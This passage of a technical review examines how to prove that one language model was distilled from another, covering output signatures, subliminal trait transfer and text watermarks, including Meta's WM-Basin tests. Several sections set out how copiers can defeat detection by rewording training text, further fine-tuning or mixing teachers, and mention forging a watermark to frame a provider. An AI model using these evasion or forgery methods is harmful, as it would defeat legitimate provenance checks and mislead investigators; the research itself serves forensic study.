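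Coslett found that distillation alone accounted for almost all of the apparent movement towards the target ($R^2 = 0.995$, where 1 is a perfect fit). In the follow-up, he put the attack's contribution at 4.8%. The same geometry explains the same-family failure, because those targets lay in roughly the opposite direction from the teacher. If a target and the teacher were in exactly opposite directions, each 1 unit from the student's starting point, a student that moved 0.7 units towards the teacher would finish 1.7 units from the target, a convergence of −70%.

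So this attack did little to redirect the student, but the result could still fool an investigator. If the target's owner found 68% convergence and didn't test any other candidate teacher, the owner would seem to have a strong case against a developer that had never used its model. The figure could be even higher for a closer target. A student moving straight towards its real teacher could reach 86% convergence on a target 7.8 degrees away just by passing near it.

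Sionic AI made much the same mistake with Upstage. A fair comparison here would include the real teacher, but the investigator may not know which model that is.

The 7.8-degree alignment may not have been due to chance either. Even in three dimensions, two random directions come that close only about 0.5% of the time, and in higher dimensions they do so even less often. Coslett attributes the alignment to models clustering more by capability than by developer. If so, an investigator should expect to find other models in nearly the same direction as the teacher.

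Clustering by capability means that a developer who improves a model with its own data might move the model's signature in the same direction as a distilled student's. To rule this out, an investigator would need to measure how often the test flags models that reached similar ability without the teacher.

Redirection was also difficult in a different kind of experiment, described in *models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Researchers had teacher models write answers in the style of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, giving some teachers the name of the model to imitate and others anonymous examples of its writing. They then fine-tuned student models on the answers and checked which model family each student identified with.

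Across 36 fine-tunes, identification with the family that wrote the text was 17.7 percentage points above the level for students trained on human data. Identification with the imitated family hardly changed. The post sums this up as "You can speak more like Gemini and still become Claude". Its authors are confident in the pattern but less sure of its cause. A model's stated identity is a much cruder signature than a residual vector, and easier for a developer to change deliberately. Still, the experiment suggests that imitating another model's style does not automatically transfer that model's identity to a student.

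### Direction as well as distance

Coslett's follow-up adds a measure of direction. Draw one arrow from the student's starting point to its finishing point, and another from the starting point to the teacher. The cosine of the angle $\theta$ between them is 1 if the student moved straight towards the teacher, 0 if it moved at a right angle and −1 if it moved directly away. The law of cosines gives it from three distances:

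$$\cos\theta = \frac{d(B,S)^2 + d(B,T)^2 - d(S,T)^2}{2\,d(B,S)\,d(B,T)}$$

This also corrects the opposite error. In one experiment, convergence was negative although the cosine was 0.91, so the student had moved in the right direction but finished farther from its teacher. That can happen when the two start close together, because the student can overshoot. For example, if the teacher is 0.5 away and the student moves 1.0 at a cosine of 0.91, the student ends 0.58 from the teacher, a convergence of −17%. Coslett recommends relying on direction when the starting distance is below about 1.0 on his scale.

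For the follow-up, he trained 24 distilled checkpoints in seven experimental arms. The teachers came from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, and the students were four models with 0.5 to 2 billion parameters. Some students learned from the teacher's probabilities and others from its text alone. The text-only students are the most relevant to the accusations against Chinese companies, which mostly concern harvested text.

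All 14 checkpoints from the later stages of training had a cosine above 0.8, and 13 were above 0.85. The strongest convergence, 85.8%, was in a small Llama student of a Mistral teacher, so the effect did not depend on the teacher and student belonging to the same model family. These results are considerably better evidence than a single teacher-student pair would be. Larger models, and models given months of further training, could behave differently.

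However, the directional measure could still confuse the teacher with a neighbouring model. A cosine of 0.85 means the student's path was about 32 degrees off the teacher's direction. Another model 7.8 degrees from the teacher could be anywhere from 24 to 40 degrees off that path, with a cosine between 0.91 and 0.77. The wrong model could therefore score higher than the real teacher. Direction can explain why a student seemed to approach a spoof target, but choosing between two closely aligned teachers requires a more precise test.

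Coslett had more success with the easier task of recognising which model is answering. He measured 14 models from OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI service and xAI in three sessions, and none passed for another in 182 comparisons. He also tested speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text to speed up a large one. It shifted the signature by 10.6% of the distance between the models, too little to interfere with recognition. This check might catch a service that secretly sends requests to someone else's model, if the service returned enough log-probabilities, but it would not show which model the answering model had been distilled from.

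### When imitation pulls a student towards its teacher

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) contains a theorem close to Coslett's claim. The paper found that a student can acquire a trait from training data that seem unrelated to it. For example, a teacher that preferred a particular animal wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on them came to share the preference. The theorem gives conditions under which this must happen.

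Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher takes one small training step, $\Delta_T$. Its outputs on some input change by about $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ gives the effect of each weight on each output. The student, still at $\theta_0$, now takes one step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. With learning rate $\eta$, that step is

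$$\Delta_S = \eta J^\top J\Delta_T$$

The overlap between the two steps is therefore

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta \lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \geq 0$$

Because a squared length cannot be negative, the student's weights move at least partly in the teacher's direction, unless the teacher's step did not change the outputs on that input. This holds whatever the input is about. If the teacher's step reduced its error on some task, the student's step also tends to reduce the error on that task, even though the student was never trained on it.

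*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) traces this effect through a network's layers. The pull towards the teacher weakens when the student imitates few outputs relative to the number of units in the layer that produces them.

The theorem covers only the student's first step from a shared starting point. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the theorem doesn't guarantee later steps will continue in the teacher's direction. The paper also describes a trade-off in which a teacher that has moved further from the starting point gives the student a clearer signal at first, but the student may recover a smaller share of the teacher's movement over many steps.

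The theorem does not cover Coslett's cross-family results because it assumes that the student and teacher start with the same weights, and a Llama student and a Mistral teacher do not. It also describes how the weights move, whereas his functional signature is a property of the outputs. Finally, it assumes that the student is trained only to imitate the teacher. A copier who adds a second training goal changes the student's training step, so the theorem does not rule out erasure.

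Researchers disagree about how much the shared starting point matters. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is necessary because the student must connect patterns in the data to traits in the same arbitrary way as the teacher does. The paper uses this to explain why shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal in earlier experiments.

More recent results contradict the claim that it is necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the number experiment with small open models whose starting weights and training data they could compare. They trained thousands of students and counted those that preferred the target animal more strongly than any control student did.

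| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
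| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The points are percentage points of probability that the student names the animal. Across architectures, 774 students exceeded every control, while chance would produce more than 229 such students only about 5% of the time. So the trait passes between different models, but much more weakly than between copies of the same model. The medians exclude students that failed to exceed the controls, so they overstate the typical effect.

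Swapping the teacher and student sometimes changed the strength of the transfer a great deal. This is a reason for caution about negative results, because some students may be poor at picking up a teacher's traits.

Tang and colleagues also tested how much of the signal depended on the order of the numbers by replacing the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. This preserved 40 to 92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5 to 36% in OLMo. Because scrambling the data can leave much of a signal intact in one model and remove most of it in another, it is hard to predict from one laboratory test how well erasure would work elsewhere.

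The most direct challenge to the claim that "the geometry forbids it" comes from a much simpler system. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) trained a small teacher network to recognise handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They then trained a student with the same starting weights to match only the three extra outputs, using images of random noise. The student still recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

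During the student's training, the direction that best improved its imitation of the teacher's extra outputs was almost at right angles to the direction that best improved digit recognition. The cosine between them, measured at each step, averaged only 0.0075. But it was positive on 78% of steps, and the small gains in digit recognition accumulated.

Kitkana and Arora then removed the part of each imitation step that would have improved digit recognition. Accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still imitated the extra outputs just as well. Imitation was barely affected because, to a first approximation, removing the overlap reduces its progress by a fraction $\cos^2\phi$, where $\phi$ is the angle between the imitation direction and the direction that improves digit recognition. At a cosine of 0.0075, the reduction is less than 0.01%.

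Liminal training, a gentler method, failed to stop the transfer. It keeps the student's outputs close to their original values at first and gradually relaxes the constraint. This reduced the overlap early on, but the student still reached 49% accuracy. The result resembles Coslett's finding that a signature can weaken briefly and then return, although here a more precise intervention did stop the transfer.

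The precise intervention relied on information that a copier may not have. Kitkana and Arora used a set of labelled digits to calculate which direction to remove, so they knew which trait they wanted to suppress. A copier would have to know, or guess, which signature an investigator would measure. The trait in Kitkana and Arora's experiment was also easier to separate from the training, because it was in outputs that the student never trained on. Coslett's signature is in the same probabilities the student learns to imitate, so removing it is likely to interfere with distillation much more.

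## A teacher that watermarks its text: Meta's tests of what survives

A watermark is a deliberate signature, unlike Coslett's, which arose by accident during training. Researchers call a watermark radioactive if it leaves a detectable trace in students. In *Watermark Basins* (2026), Chang, Elsahar and colleagues at Meta tested how well that trace lasts. They developed a test that needs only a suspect model's answers, and it recognised far more distilled students than the earlier method did. Compression and light reinforcement learning did little to hide the students. A short round of ordinary further training hid them, as did rewording the training text, and neither change lowered their scores on school maths.

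### How a key marks text

A watermarking teacher uses its secret key and the last few tokens it has written to calculate a number for every token it might write next. The numbers look random to anyone without the key. The watermark's window is how many preceding tokens the calculation uses. Meta tested windows of one, two and three tokens.

The green-list watermark uses these numbers to bias the teacher. They divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, with a new division for each window, and the teacher raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount. A detector with the key counts the green tokens. If a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of $T$ tokens should contain about $\gamma T$ of them, so the detector measures how far the actual count $G$ exceeds that:

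$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should have about 50 green tokens. A count of 80 gives $z = 4.9$, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in a million unmarked texts.

Biasing changes how the teacher writes, since it now uses green words more often than it otherwise would. A coupling watermark, such as the SynthID-Text method behind Claude's, avoids this by using the key's numbers in place of the usual random draw. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, explain the best-known version, Gumbel-max. The key gives each candidate token $v$ a number $R_v$ between 0 and 1, and the teacher, which gives the token a probability of $p_v$, writes whichever token has the largest value of

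$$R_v^{1/p_v}$$

Suppose the teacher gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4, and the key gives them the numbers 0.5 and 0.9. The two values are $0.5^{1/0.6} \approx 0.31$ and $0.9^{1/0.4} \approx 0.77$, so the teacher writes "grey".

Over many keys, the teacher would still write "grey" 40% of the time. The token with the largest $R_v^{1/p_v}$ is also the one with the smallest $-\ln(R_v)/p_v$. When $R_v$ is random, $-\ln(R_v)/p_v$ behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate $p_v$. The probability that a given event happens first is its rate divided by the total rate, which is $p_v$ because the probabilities add up to 1.

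To detect the watermark, the key's owner recalculates $R$ for each token in the text and adds up $-\ln(1-R)$. The sum averages 1 per token in unmarked text and more in marked text. Tokens the teacher was almost certain to write anyway provide little evidence of the watermark, because the key could hardly have changed them.

With Gumbel-max, the same prompt always gets the same answer. TextSeal, the default watermark in Meta's distillation tests, restores some variety by switching at random between two keys, using the second for 10% of tokens. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's successor to TextSeal detects 8 to 22 percentage points more 100-token answers at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Student models might not inherit the new watermark any more strongly, since that also depends on how well they learn the pattern.

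### Why a student inherits the mark

A coupling watermark leaves the teacher's probabilities unchanged only on average over many keys, and a provider may use the same key for a long time. If that key gives "grey" a high number after a certain pair of words, it does so every time those words appear. "Grey" then follows them too often in the teacher's text, and SFT moves the student's probabilities towards the frequencies in that text, whether or not the copier knows about the watermark.

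In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a student model, Llama 2 7B, on 640,000 watermarked passages written by a teacher, another copy of the same model. The student then wrote watermarked text without any watermarking software. It easily learned watermarks that visibly distort the teacher's text, but needed more data to learn subtler ones.

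A student can learn the pattern only for windows it sees repeatedly. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000 one-token windows but 125 trillion three-token windows. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025), Pan, Liu and colleagues trained students on 200,000 marked question-and-answer pairs, then tested a million tokens of a student's writing for the green-list mark. The p-value was about $10^{-2537}$ with a one-token window and $10^{-23}$ with two. With three tokens it was 0.14, so the researchers could no longer detect the mark.

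### Counting marked tokens

The watermark usually leaves too faint a trace in the suspect's answers for the detector to pick up directly. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes a more selective test. The investigator asks the suspect the kind of question the copier probably asked the teacher, then scores a token only if the tokens just before it also appear in watermarked text from the teacher, because the student could have learned the watermark's pattern only from sequences in that text.

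The investigator counts each combination of window and token only once, because otherwise one chance match would be counted hundreds of times if a model kept repeating a phrase. The investigator also leaves out any window that appears in the prompt, since the prompt may contain marked text that the suspect model could copy. Without these precautions, models that had never seen marked text received an average p-value below $10^{-30}$, which would look like overwhelming evidence that they had been trained on it. With them, the average was 0.42, close to the expected 0.5.

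An investigator who has the suspect model's weights can detect the watermark more easily by feeding marked text through the model and scoring its prediction for the next token at every position. Sander and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 1 on mixtures of marked and unmarked answers from Llama 2, whose watermark used a two-token window. With the weights, they detected the mark at a p-value below $10^{-5}$ when 5% of the training text was marked, even when testing the student on text outside its training data. With only the student's answers, they needed about 10% of the training text to be marked.

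Having the exact text the student trained on helps even more. In the TextSeal paper, Sander and colleagues fed a student its own training text and obtained a p-value of $3.7 \times 10^{-110}$ with a three-token window. Chang and colleagues found that the answers-only version of the counting test detects almost nothing with a window of that size.

### Separating the key from the task

Chang and colleagues wanted a signal that did not depend on the same few tokens recurring. They taught maths to two students, using the same base model and the same prompts, but trained one on marked answers from the teacher and the other on unmarked answers.

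Call the change in the first student's weights $\Delta_{\text{total}}$ and the change in the second student's $\Delta_{\text{task}}$. The key direction is what remains of the first after removing the part that lies along the second:

$$\Delta_{\text{key}} = \Delta_{\text{total}} - \frac{\langle \Delta_{\text{total}}, \Delta_{\text{task}}\rangle}{\lVert\Delta_{\text{task}}\rVert^2}\,\Delta_{\text{task}}$$

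In a model with two weights, the unmarked text might change them by (2, 0) and the marked text by (1.9, 0.3). The key direction is then (0, 0.3).

Chang and colleagues moved the marked student's weights step by step along the key direction and the task direction, and ran the white-box counting test at each point. A few steps along the key direction destroyed the signal, but it stayed readable after much longer moves along the task direction. They call the region where the signal stays readable the watermark basin. It is narrow in the key direction and long in the task direction, and they expected later training to move a student along its length rather than out of it.

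The map comes from one student and one key. The key direction may also contain noise as well as the watermark. If the researchers had trained a third student on a fresh sample of unmarked answers, its weights would also have differed somewhat from the second student's, because the words in the answers are chosen randomly. Comparing the two unmarked students would show how much of the key direction is noise.

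### Finding the key direction in text

An outsider without the suspect's weights cannot do this subtraction. The new test, WM-Basin, uses a small open model as a stand-in, called the probe. For each prompt $x$ and answer $y$, the investigator calculates

$$g(x,y) = \nabla_\theta \log p_{\text{probe}}(y \mid x)$$

This gradient is the direction in which moving the probe's adjustable weights $\theta$ would make the answer more likely. Its average over 1,900 of the suspect's answers shows roughly how training on the suspect's text would begin to change the probe. The teacher's owner computes the same average for fresh answers that the teacher writes with its real key. If the suspect has inherited the watermark, the two averages should point partly in the same direction.

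The suspect's and teacher's gradients would point partly the same way in any case, because both sets of answers are English prose about maths, laid out in steps. To remove what they share, Chang and colleagues collected answers from 43 unrelated open models at three temperature settings. They found the 100 directions in which those models' gradients varied most and deleted them from every gradient. The suspect's score is the cosine between its remaining gradient and the teacher's.

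No natural cutoff separates the cosine of a copied model from that of an independent one, so the owner repeats the calculation with decoy keys. These come from the same random generator as the real key, but the owner has never used them to serve customers. The p-value is the real key's rank divided by the total number of keys, as in Chen and Du's test. With 999 decoys, the p-value is $1/1000 = 0.001$ if the real key ranks first and $5/1000 = 0.005$ if four decoys score higher. The owner would need 9,999 decoys to reach 0.0001. Producing teacher text under 1,000 keys took about 450 hours on a single graphics processor, but the owner can reuse the text for every suspect. Testing each suspect then takes about 1.6 hours.

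Chen and Du trained innocent models that resembled the suspect, but ranking the real key against decoys makes this unnecessary. If the suspect never learned from text watermarked with the real key, that key is no more likely than any decoy to rank first, however the company built its model. The same reasoning applies to the random nine-digit number hidden in an article.

A test could still give a false positive by picking up the teacher's style rather than the key. Chang and colleagues checked for this with 50 students trained on unmarked answers from the same teacher. None tested positive, even at the 5% threshold.

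The nominal false-positive rate is an average over possible keys, and a provider's own key may have a higher rate. At a nominal rate of 5%, the median key flagged 4.3% of the tests on innocent models, while one key in ten flagged at least 9.9%. The worst key flagged 23 to 26%, depending on the window. Chance alone would produce some spread among 1,000 keys, but it would rarely push the worst one above 13.5%. If a provider used a single key for all its text, that key's false-positive rate would apply to every accusation, so the provider should test the key on many innocent models before accusing anyone.

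Even when investigators correctly detect a watermark, they can be wrong about how it got there. Rerouting of the kind Anthropic attributes to Moonshot would also produce watermarked answers. Gu and colleagues warn that somebody could teach a model another provider's watermark to incriminate that provider, a form of forgery discussed later.

### How many students the test finds

For the main experiment, Chang and colleagues distilled one teacher, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, into 24 kinds of student, ranging from 135 million to 8.2 billion parameters. They trained 1,200 students per window, each on about 1,900 watermarked reasoning traces for maths problems. The table shows the share of students that each test detected from their answers alone.

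| Window | WM-Basin, 5% false positives | Token counting, 5% | WM-Basin, 0.1% false positives | Token counting, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 92% | 71% | 79% | 29% |
| 2 tokens | 86% | 52% | 66% | 12% |
| 3 tokens | 80% | 20% | 45% | 1.3% |

This is a large improvement, especially at the longer windows. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being a distilled copy before the test. If the test detects 45% of copies and wrongly flags 0.1% of other models, a positive result raises that chance to 96%.

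The new test mostly missed students that had failed to learn maths. Chang and colleagues conclude that evading detection means "giving up the capability that motivated distillation", but their results include exceptions. Students built on Qwen3-8B-Base solved 87% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, yet at a three-token window the test caught only 24% of these students at the 0.1% rate. Students built on Llama-Guard-3-1B solved about 4% of the problems, and the test caught 56% of these students at a one-token window. More importantly, none of the students' trainers was trying to evade detection, so the link between ability and detection is weak evidence of what a copier could achieve by trying.

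The main experiment also favored the investigator because all the training text was marked. When Chang and colleagues mixed in unmarked text from the same teacher, with a three-token window, detection was no better than chance if 10% or less of the text was marked. The detection rate passed 90%, at a 1% false-positive rate, once 75% was marked. A company that trains on text from many sources could easily have too little marked text for the test to work, even if it isn't trying to hide anything.

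Using several watermarked teachers causes a similar problem. Pan and colleagues trained a student on equal amounts of text from two teachers, one with a green-list mark and the other with SynthID-Text. Both marks became harder to detect, with the p-value rising from about $10^{-28}$ to $10^{-9}$ for the green-list mark and from $10^{-10}$ to 0.003 for SynthID-Text. Adding more teachers while keeping the total amount of text constant made the marks even harder to detect, and the student's performance stayed about the same.

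Other ordinary choices by the copier also affect detection. Most of these students learned through a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights whose number depends on a setting called rank. At a 1% false-positive rate and a three-token window, detection rose from 16% at rank 16 to 100% at rank 512. Sampling the teacher at a lower temperature also weakened the evidence, because the teacher picks its most likely word more often and the key has less influence on the choice. Chang and colleagues detected 99% of students at temperature 1 and 51% at temperature 0.5, while the counting test's detection rate fell from 9% to 2%.

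Detection also depended on the teacher and the watermark. At the 0.1% rate and the longest window, WM-Basin detected every student of Llama-3.1-8B but only 30% of the students of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. With SynthID-Text instead of TextSeal, it detected 78%. That result is encouraging for a provider such as Anthropic, but the students in that test had also learned only from marked text.

The investigator's questions have to resemble the questions the copier used. Chang and colleagues tested 100 student models trained on maths problems from the OpenR1-Math dataset, using five kinds of question and the three-token window.

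| Questions put to the suspect | Detected at 5% false positives | Detected at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Math, new problems | 95% | 45% |
| MATH, competition problems | 65% | 9% |
| GSM8K, school problems | 22% | 1% |
| Programming | 8% | 0% |
| General chat | 4% | 0% |

Outside maths the test was close to guessing. It was also weak on GSM8K, so choosing the right subject isn't always enough.

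Detection also depends on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. In the main experiment, the investigator gave each suspect the same system prompt the copier had used in training, which a real investigator would seldom know. The tests in the table above used a neutral prompt. For comparable students and the same kind of maths problem, detection at the 0.1% rate was 88% with the matching prompt and 45% with the neutral one. Chang and colleagues write that a new prompt does not by itself prevent detection, which is true at the 5% rate but understates the loss at 0.1%.

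### Compression and reinforcement learning

A copier can try to erase the watermark by changing the finished student or the text it learns from. Chang and colleagues tried both. The next table gives their results with WM-Basin at a three-token window. Accuracy is measured on GSM8K, and the starting values differ slightly because the experiments used different groups of students.

| Treatment | Accuracy without and with it | Detected at 5% false positives | Detected at 0.1% |
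|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% | 100% | 80% |
| 8-bit quantization | 70.7% → 70.0% | 100% | 85% |
| Pruning 10% of weights | 70.7% → 77.3% | 99% | 77% |
| Pruning 20% of weights | 70.7% → 57.6% | 91% | 49% |
| 4-bit quantization | 70.7% → 45.4% | 46% | 10% |
| Reinforcement learning on maths | 68.0% → 68.5% | 100% | 53% |
| Further SFT, multilingual maths | 69.0% → 75.0% | 21% | 0% |
| Further SFT, code and science | 69.0% → 71.3% | 6% | 0% |
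| Mild rewriting of training text | 68–69% → above 77% | 90% | 25% |
| Moderate rewriting | 68–69% → above 77% | 5% | 0% |
| Aggressive rewriting | 68–69% → above 77% | 0% | 0% |

Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits, and pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. Mild versions of both left the student capable, but the test could still detect the watermark. Harsher versions weakened the watermark but also damaged the student. The compression results are good evidence for the claim that evading detection makes a student less capable.

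Chang and colleagues explain this by the direction in which compression moves the weights. Every form of compression moved the weights at least a thousand times further at right angles to the key direction than along it. On its own, this only weakly supports the idea of a basin, because almost any change would look similar. In a model with three billion weights, a random change typically has a cosine of only about 0.00002 with any chosen direction.

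The reinforcement learning experiments rewarded students for answering maths problems correctly, solving logic puzzles or following instructions. WM-Basin still detected every student at the 5% rate, whatever the task or window. At the 0.1% rate and the longest window, it detected about half of them.

However, this training was very light. It moved the weights by 0.05 to 0.25, compared with 2.7 to 4.8 for further SFT. Each experiment had only 10 or 20 students, and their maths scores changed by less than three points. AI companies often use reinforcement learning on a much larger scale, and a student whose weights moved further might lose more of the watermark.

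### Further training on unmarked text

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning reduced detection more than any other treatment of the finished student. Chang and colleagues gave the students two more passes of it on 1,900 unmarked reasoning traces, half about code and half about science. At a nominal 5% false-positive rate, the new test then detected 3 to 6% of the students, depending on the window, which is no better than guessing.

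This did little harm to the students' performance. Their GSM8K scores rose by 1 to 5 points, while their scores on Math-500, a set of harder problems, fell by 1 to 4. Training on 1,206 unmarked maths traces in eight languages hid the watermark less completely, and 21 to 33% of students were still detected at the 5% rate. But it raised both scores by about 4 to 7 points, so a developer might well do this kind of training just to improve a model, without intending to erase a watermark.

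After the code and science training, the older counting test held up better than WM-Basin at the shortest window. It still detected 39% of students at the 5% rate, compared with 3% for WM-Basin. An investigator might therefore want to run both tests, with a stricter threshold for each because two tests give two chances of a false positive.

Chang and colleagues argue that the watermark remains in the weights after further SFT but no longer shows in the student's answers. As evidence, they ran a white-box test in which they fed each student the marked traces it had originally learned from and scored its next-token predictions. The test still detected 92 to 99% of students at the 5% rate after the code and science training.

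A student could pass that test by memorising the text. If it has memorised a marked sentence, it will predict the marked words even if it retains no general preference for words the key favours. When Chang and colleagues used text the students had not seen, the white-box detection rate fell by 41 to 87 points. In an appendix, they accept that the result shows the students still remember their training text, "not that the watermark survives in the weights", but in the main text they write that the basin survives.

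The movement of the weights is also inconclusive. The code and science training moved them 0.15 to 0.25 back along the key direction, about 20 times as far as the multilingual training did, and it did more to hide the watermark. This is consistent with the training having carried students at least partly out of the basin. Most of the movement was in other directions, but the original map showed that a small step in the key direction could be enough.

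Remembered text can still be good evidence of distillation. A provider that has kept the suspected accounts' conversations could run this white-box test itself if it can download the suspect's weights, which rules out companies that keep their weights private. The provider would not need to know exactly which conversations the copier used. When 5% of a student's training text was marked, Sander and colleagues still obtained a p-value of about $10^{-6}$ from a collection in which only one marked text in a thousand had gone into training. This tolerance would help with proxy services, which mix the copier's requests with other traffic.

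Other studies differ on how long a watermark lasts under further training. Gu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on normal text can remove a learned watermark. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested a green-list watermark trained into two models. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on web pages, a detector recognised only 17 to 19% of their texts at a 1% false-positive rate. Detecting a watermark in a single text is harder than detecting it in a million tokens from a model, so these figures probably exaggerate the loss for a distillation case.

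Sander and colleagues found a more moderate loss when they fine-tuned a student again on text written by people. With access to the weights and 10% of the original training text marked, the p-value weakened from about $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$, which is still very strong evidence. *Leave No TRACE* (2025), which tests whether a model trained on a particular marked dataset, reports that the p-value went from $2.2 \times 10^{-94}$ to $2.6 \times 10^{-36}$ after further training on 2.94 million examples. So further training doesn't always erase a watermark, and whether it can still be detected depends a lot on how strong it was to begin with and what the investigator can see. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) reports that a mark placed in how a student solves problems, rather than in which words it uses, also remains detectable after continued training.

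### Rewriting the training text

A copier can also weaken the watermark before training the student. Chang and colleagues had a Qwen model reword the teacher's reasoning while keeping the final answers, then discarded traces that failed their usual checks for correctness and repetition. Mild rewriting left most students detectable at the 5% rate. With moderate rewriting, the detectable share fell to 33%, 15% and 5% at windows of one, two and three tokens. Each result comes from only 15 to 20 students, so one student changes it by 5 to 7 points, but the drop from 100% is far too large to be due to chance.

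The students trained on reworded traces were also better at maths. They solved more than 77% of GSM8K problems at every strength of rewriting, while students trained on the original text solved 68 to 69%. This contradicts the paper's earlier claim that a copier must give up capability to escape detection. Chang and colleagues report in the appendix that rewriting "costs the adversary no capability" and mention in their conclusion that it hides the watermark, but they leave the claim unchanged.

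The tests don't establish why the scores rose. The rewriting model belonged to the same family as the students, so its wording may have been easier for them to learn, or it may have added some skill of its own. If either is true, part of the improvement came from the rewriter rather than the original teacher.

Pan and colleagues found that rewriting text with Dipper, a model built for paraphrasing, weakened the watermark but did lower their students' scores on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended answers, by 15 to 32%. Those students learned from general questions and answers, with no check that the reworded text was still correct, whereas Chang and colleagues could check each maths answer and discard those that failed. Rewriting may therefore harm a student model least in subjects such as maths, where a program can check the answers. Pan and colleagues also tested attacks aimed at the watermark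 itself. One removed all detectable signs of it while keeping benchmark scores within 5% of the untreated student's, or higher.

Chang and colleagues also ran the white-box test on students trained on rewritten traces. When they fed the students the moderately reworded traces, the test detected 87 to 100% of the students at the 5% rate. They take this to mean that the watermark is still in the weights, but the objection about memory applies here too, because the reworded text kept some of the marked words and the students had trained on it. In practice only the copier would have that text. A provider would have the original traces, and with those the test detected 53 to 55% of students after moderate rewriting and no more than 10% after aggressive rewriting.

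## Marks designed to be learned by a student

The watermarks in Meta's tests reach a student only as a side effect of marking text. A provider could instead choose a mark that a student will learn well. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, do this with individual words. In their hardest test, they detect about twice as many students as an ordinary green-list watermark does, but the teacher's accuracy drops sharply. Other researchers plant a fact or a habit in the teacher's answers. Those marks reduce accuracy less and have survived some rewording, though mostly when the copier didn't know what to look for.

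### Choosing words by their effect on a student

A fingerprint is a behaviour that an owner plants in a model or its outputs to recognise copies later. Xu and colleagues build theirs on the green-list watermark, which boosts all green tokens equally, whether the student uses them all the time or almost never.

The owner can't know in advance which model a copier will train, so Xu and colleagues use a proxy, a small open model that stands in for the student. Let $q_t$ be the proxy's probability for token $t$, and let $L$ be the total probability it gives to all the green tokens at that point in the text. The teacher should favour tokens that would raise $L$ if the proxy trained on them. For one small training step, the rise is roughly proportional to

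$$\langle \nabla_\theta \log q_t,\ \nabla_\theta L \rangle$$

The first gradient is the direction in which training on $t$ moves the proxy's weights $\theta$, and the second is the direction that raises $L$ fastest. If the two point the same way, training on $t$ makes the proxy favour green words more. Like the subliminal-learning theorem, this comparison covers only one training step.

Working this out for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow. Xu and colleagues simplify it by assuming that training can move every token's score equally easily and independently. After they drop a term that is the same for all tokens, the result is

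$$\Delta_t = q_t\,(\mathbf{1}[t\ \text{is green}] - L)$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one. The teacher adds $\lambda\Delta_t$ to its own score for each token, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the fingerprint. The simplification is exact if the proxy trains only its final layer. Copiers usually train much more than that, so the case for the shortcut rests on the experiments.

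$\Delta_t$ is also the rate at which $L$ changes as the score of token $t$ rises. A small increase in a green token's score adds more to the green total if the proxy assigns that token a high probability than if it assigns a low one.

The table shows an example with four candidate words, assuming that the teacher and the proxy have the same original probabilities and that the temperature is 1. The strengths, 6 for the ordinary watermark and 140 for $\lambda$, come from an experiment in which the two methods reduced the teacher's accuracy by about the same amount.

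| Word | List | Original probability | $\Delta_t$ | With ordinary watermark | With the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | red | 72% | −0.158 | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| Second | green | 20% | +0.156 | 90% | over 99.9% |
| Third | red | 6% | −0.013 | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Fourth | green | 2% | +0.016 | 9% | under 0.1% |

Both methods make a green word nearly certain here. The ordinary watermark picks the implausible fourth word 9% of the time, while the new method almost always picks the second, which the teacher might well have written without a watermark.

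The difference is larger when only one word is right, as in the middle of a sum. Suppose both models give a red word a probability of 99% and a green word 0.2%, with the rest going to other red words. The ordinary watermark raises the green word's probability to about 45%. The new method leaves it below 0.4%, because $\Delta_t$ is close to zero for every token when the proxy is nearly certain of a red word.

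### Detection and its cost

Xu and colleagues tested the fingerprint on school maths (GSM8K), conversation (OASST1) and short programs (MBPP). The proxy was always a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. The student was either the same model or a Llama model of similar size. The Llama student represents the case where the owner has guessed the copier's architecture wrongly.

To test a student, they had the teacher write fresh answers to the same prompts, cut them off at many points and checked how much the student favoured green words at each one. Half the vocabulary was green, so a model that had never learned the key should average 0.5. If the average over $n$ points is $g$, the p-value is at most

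$$e^{-2n(g-0.5)^2}$$

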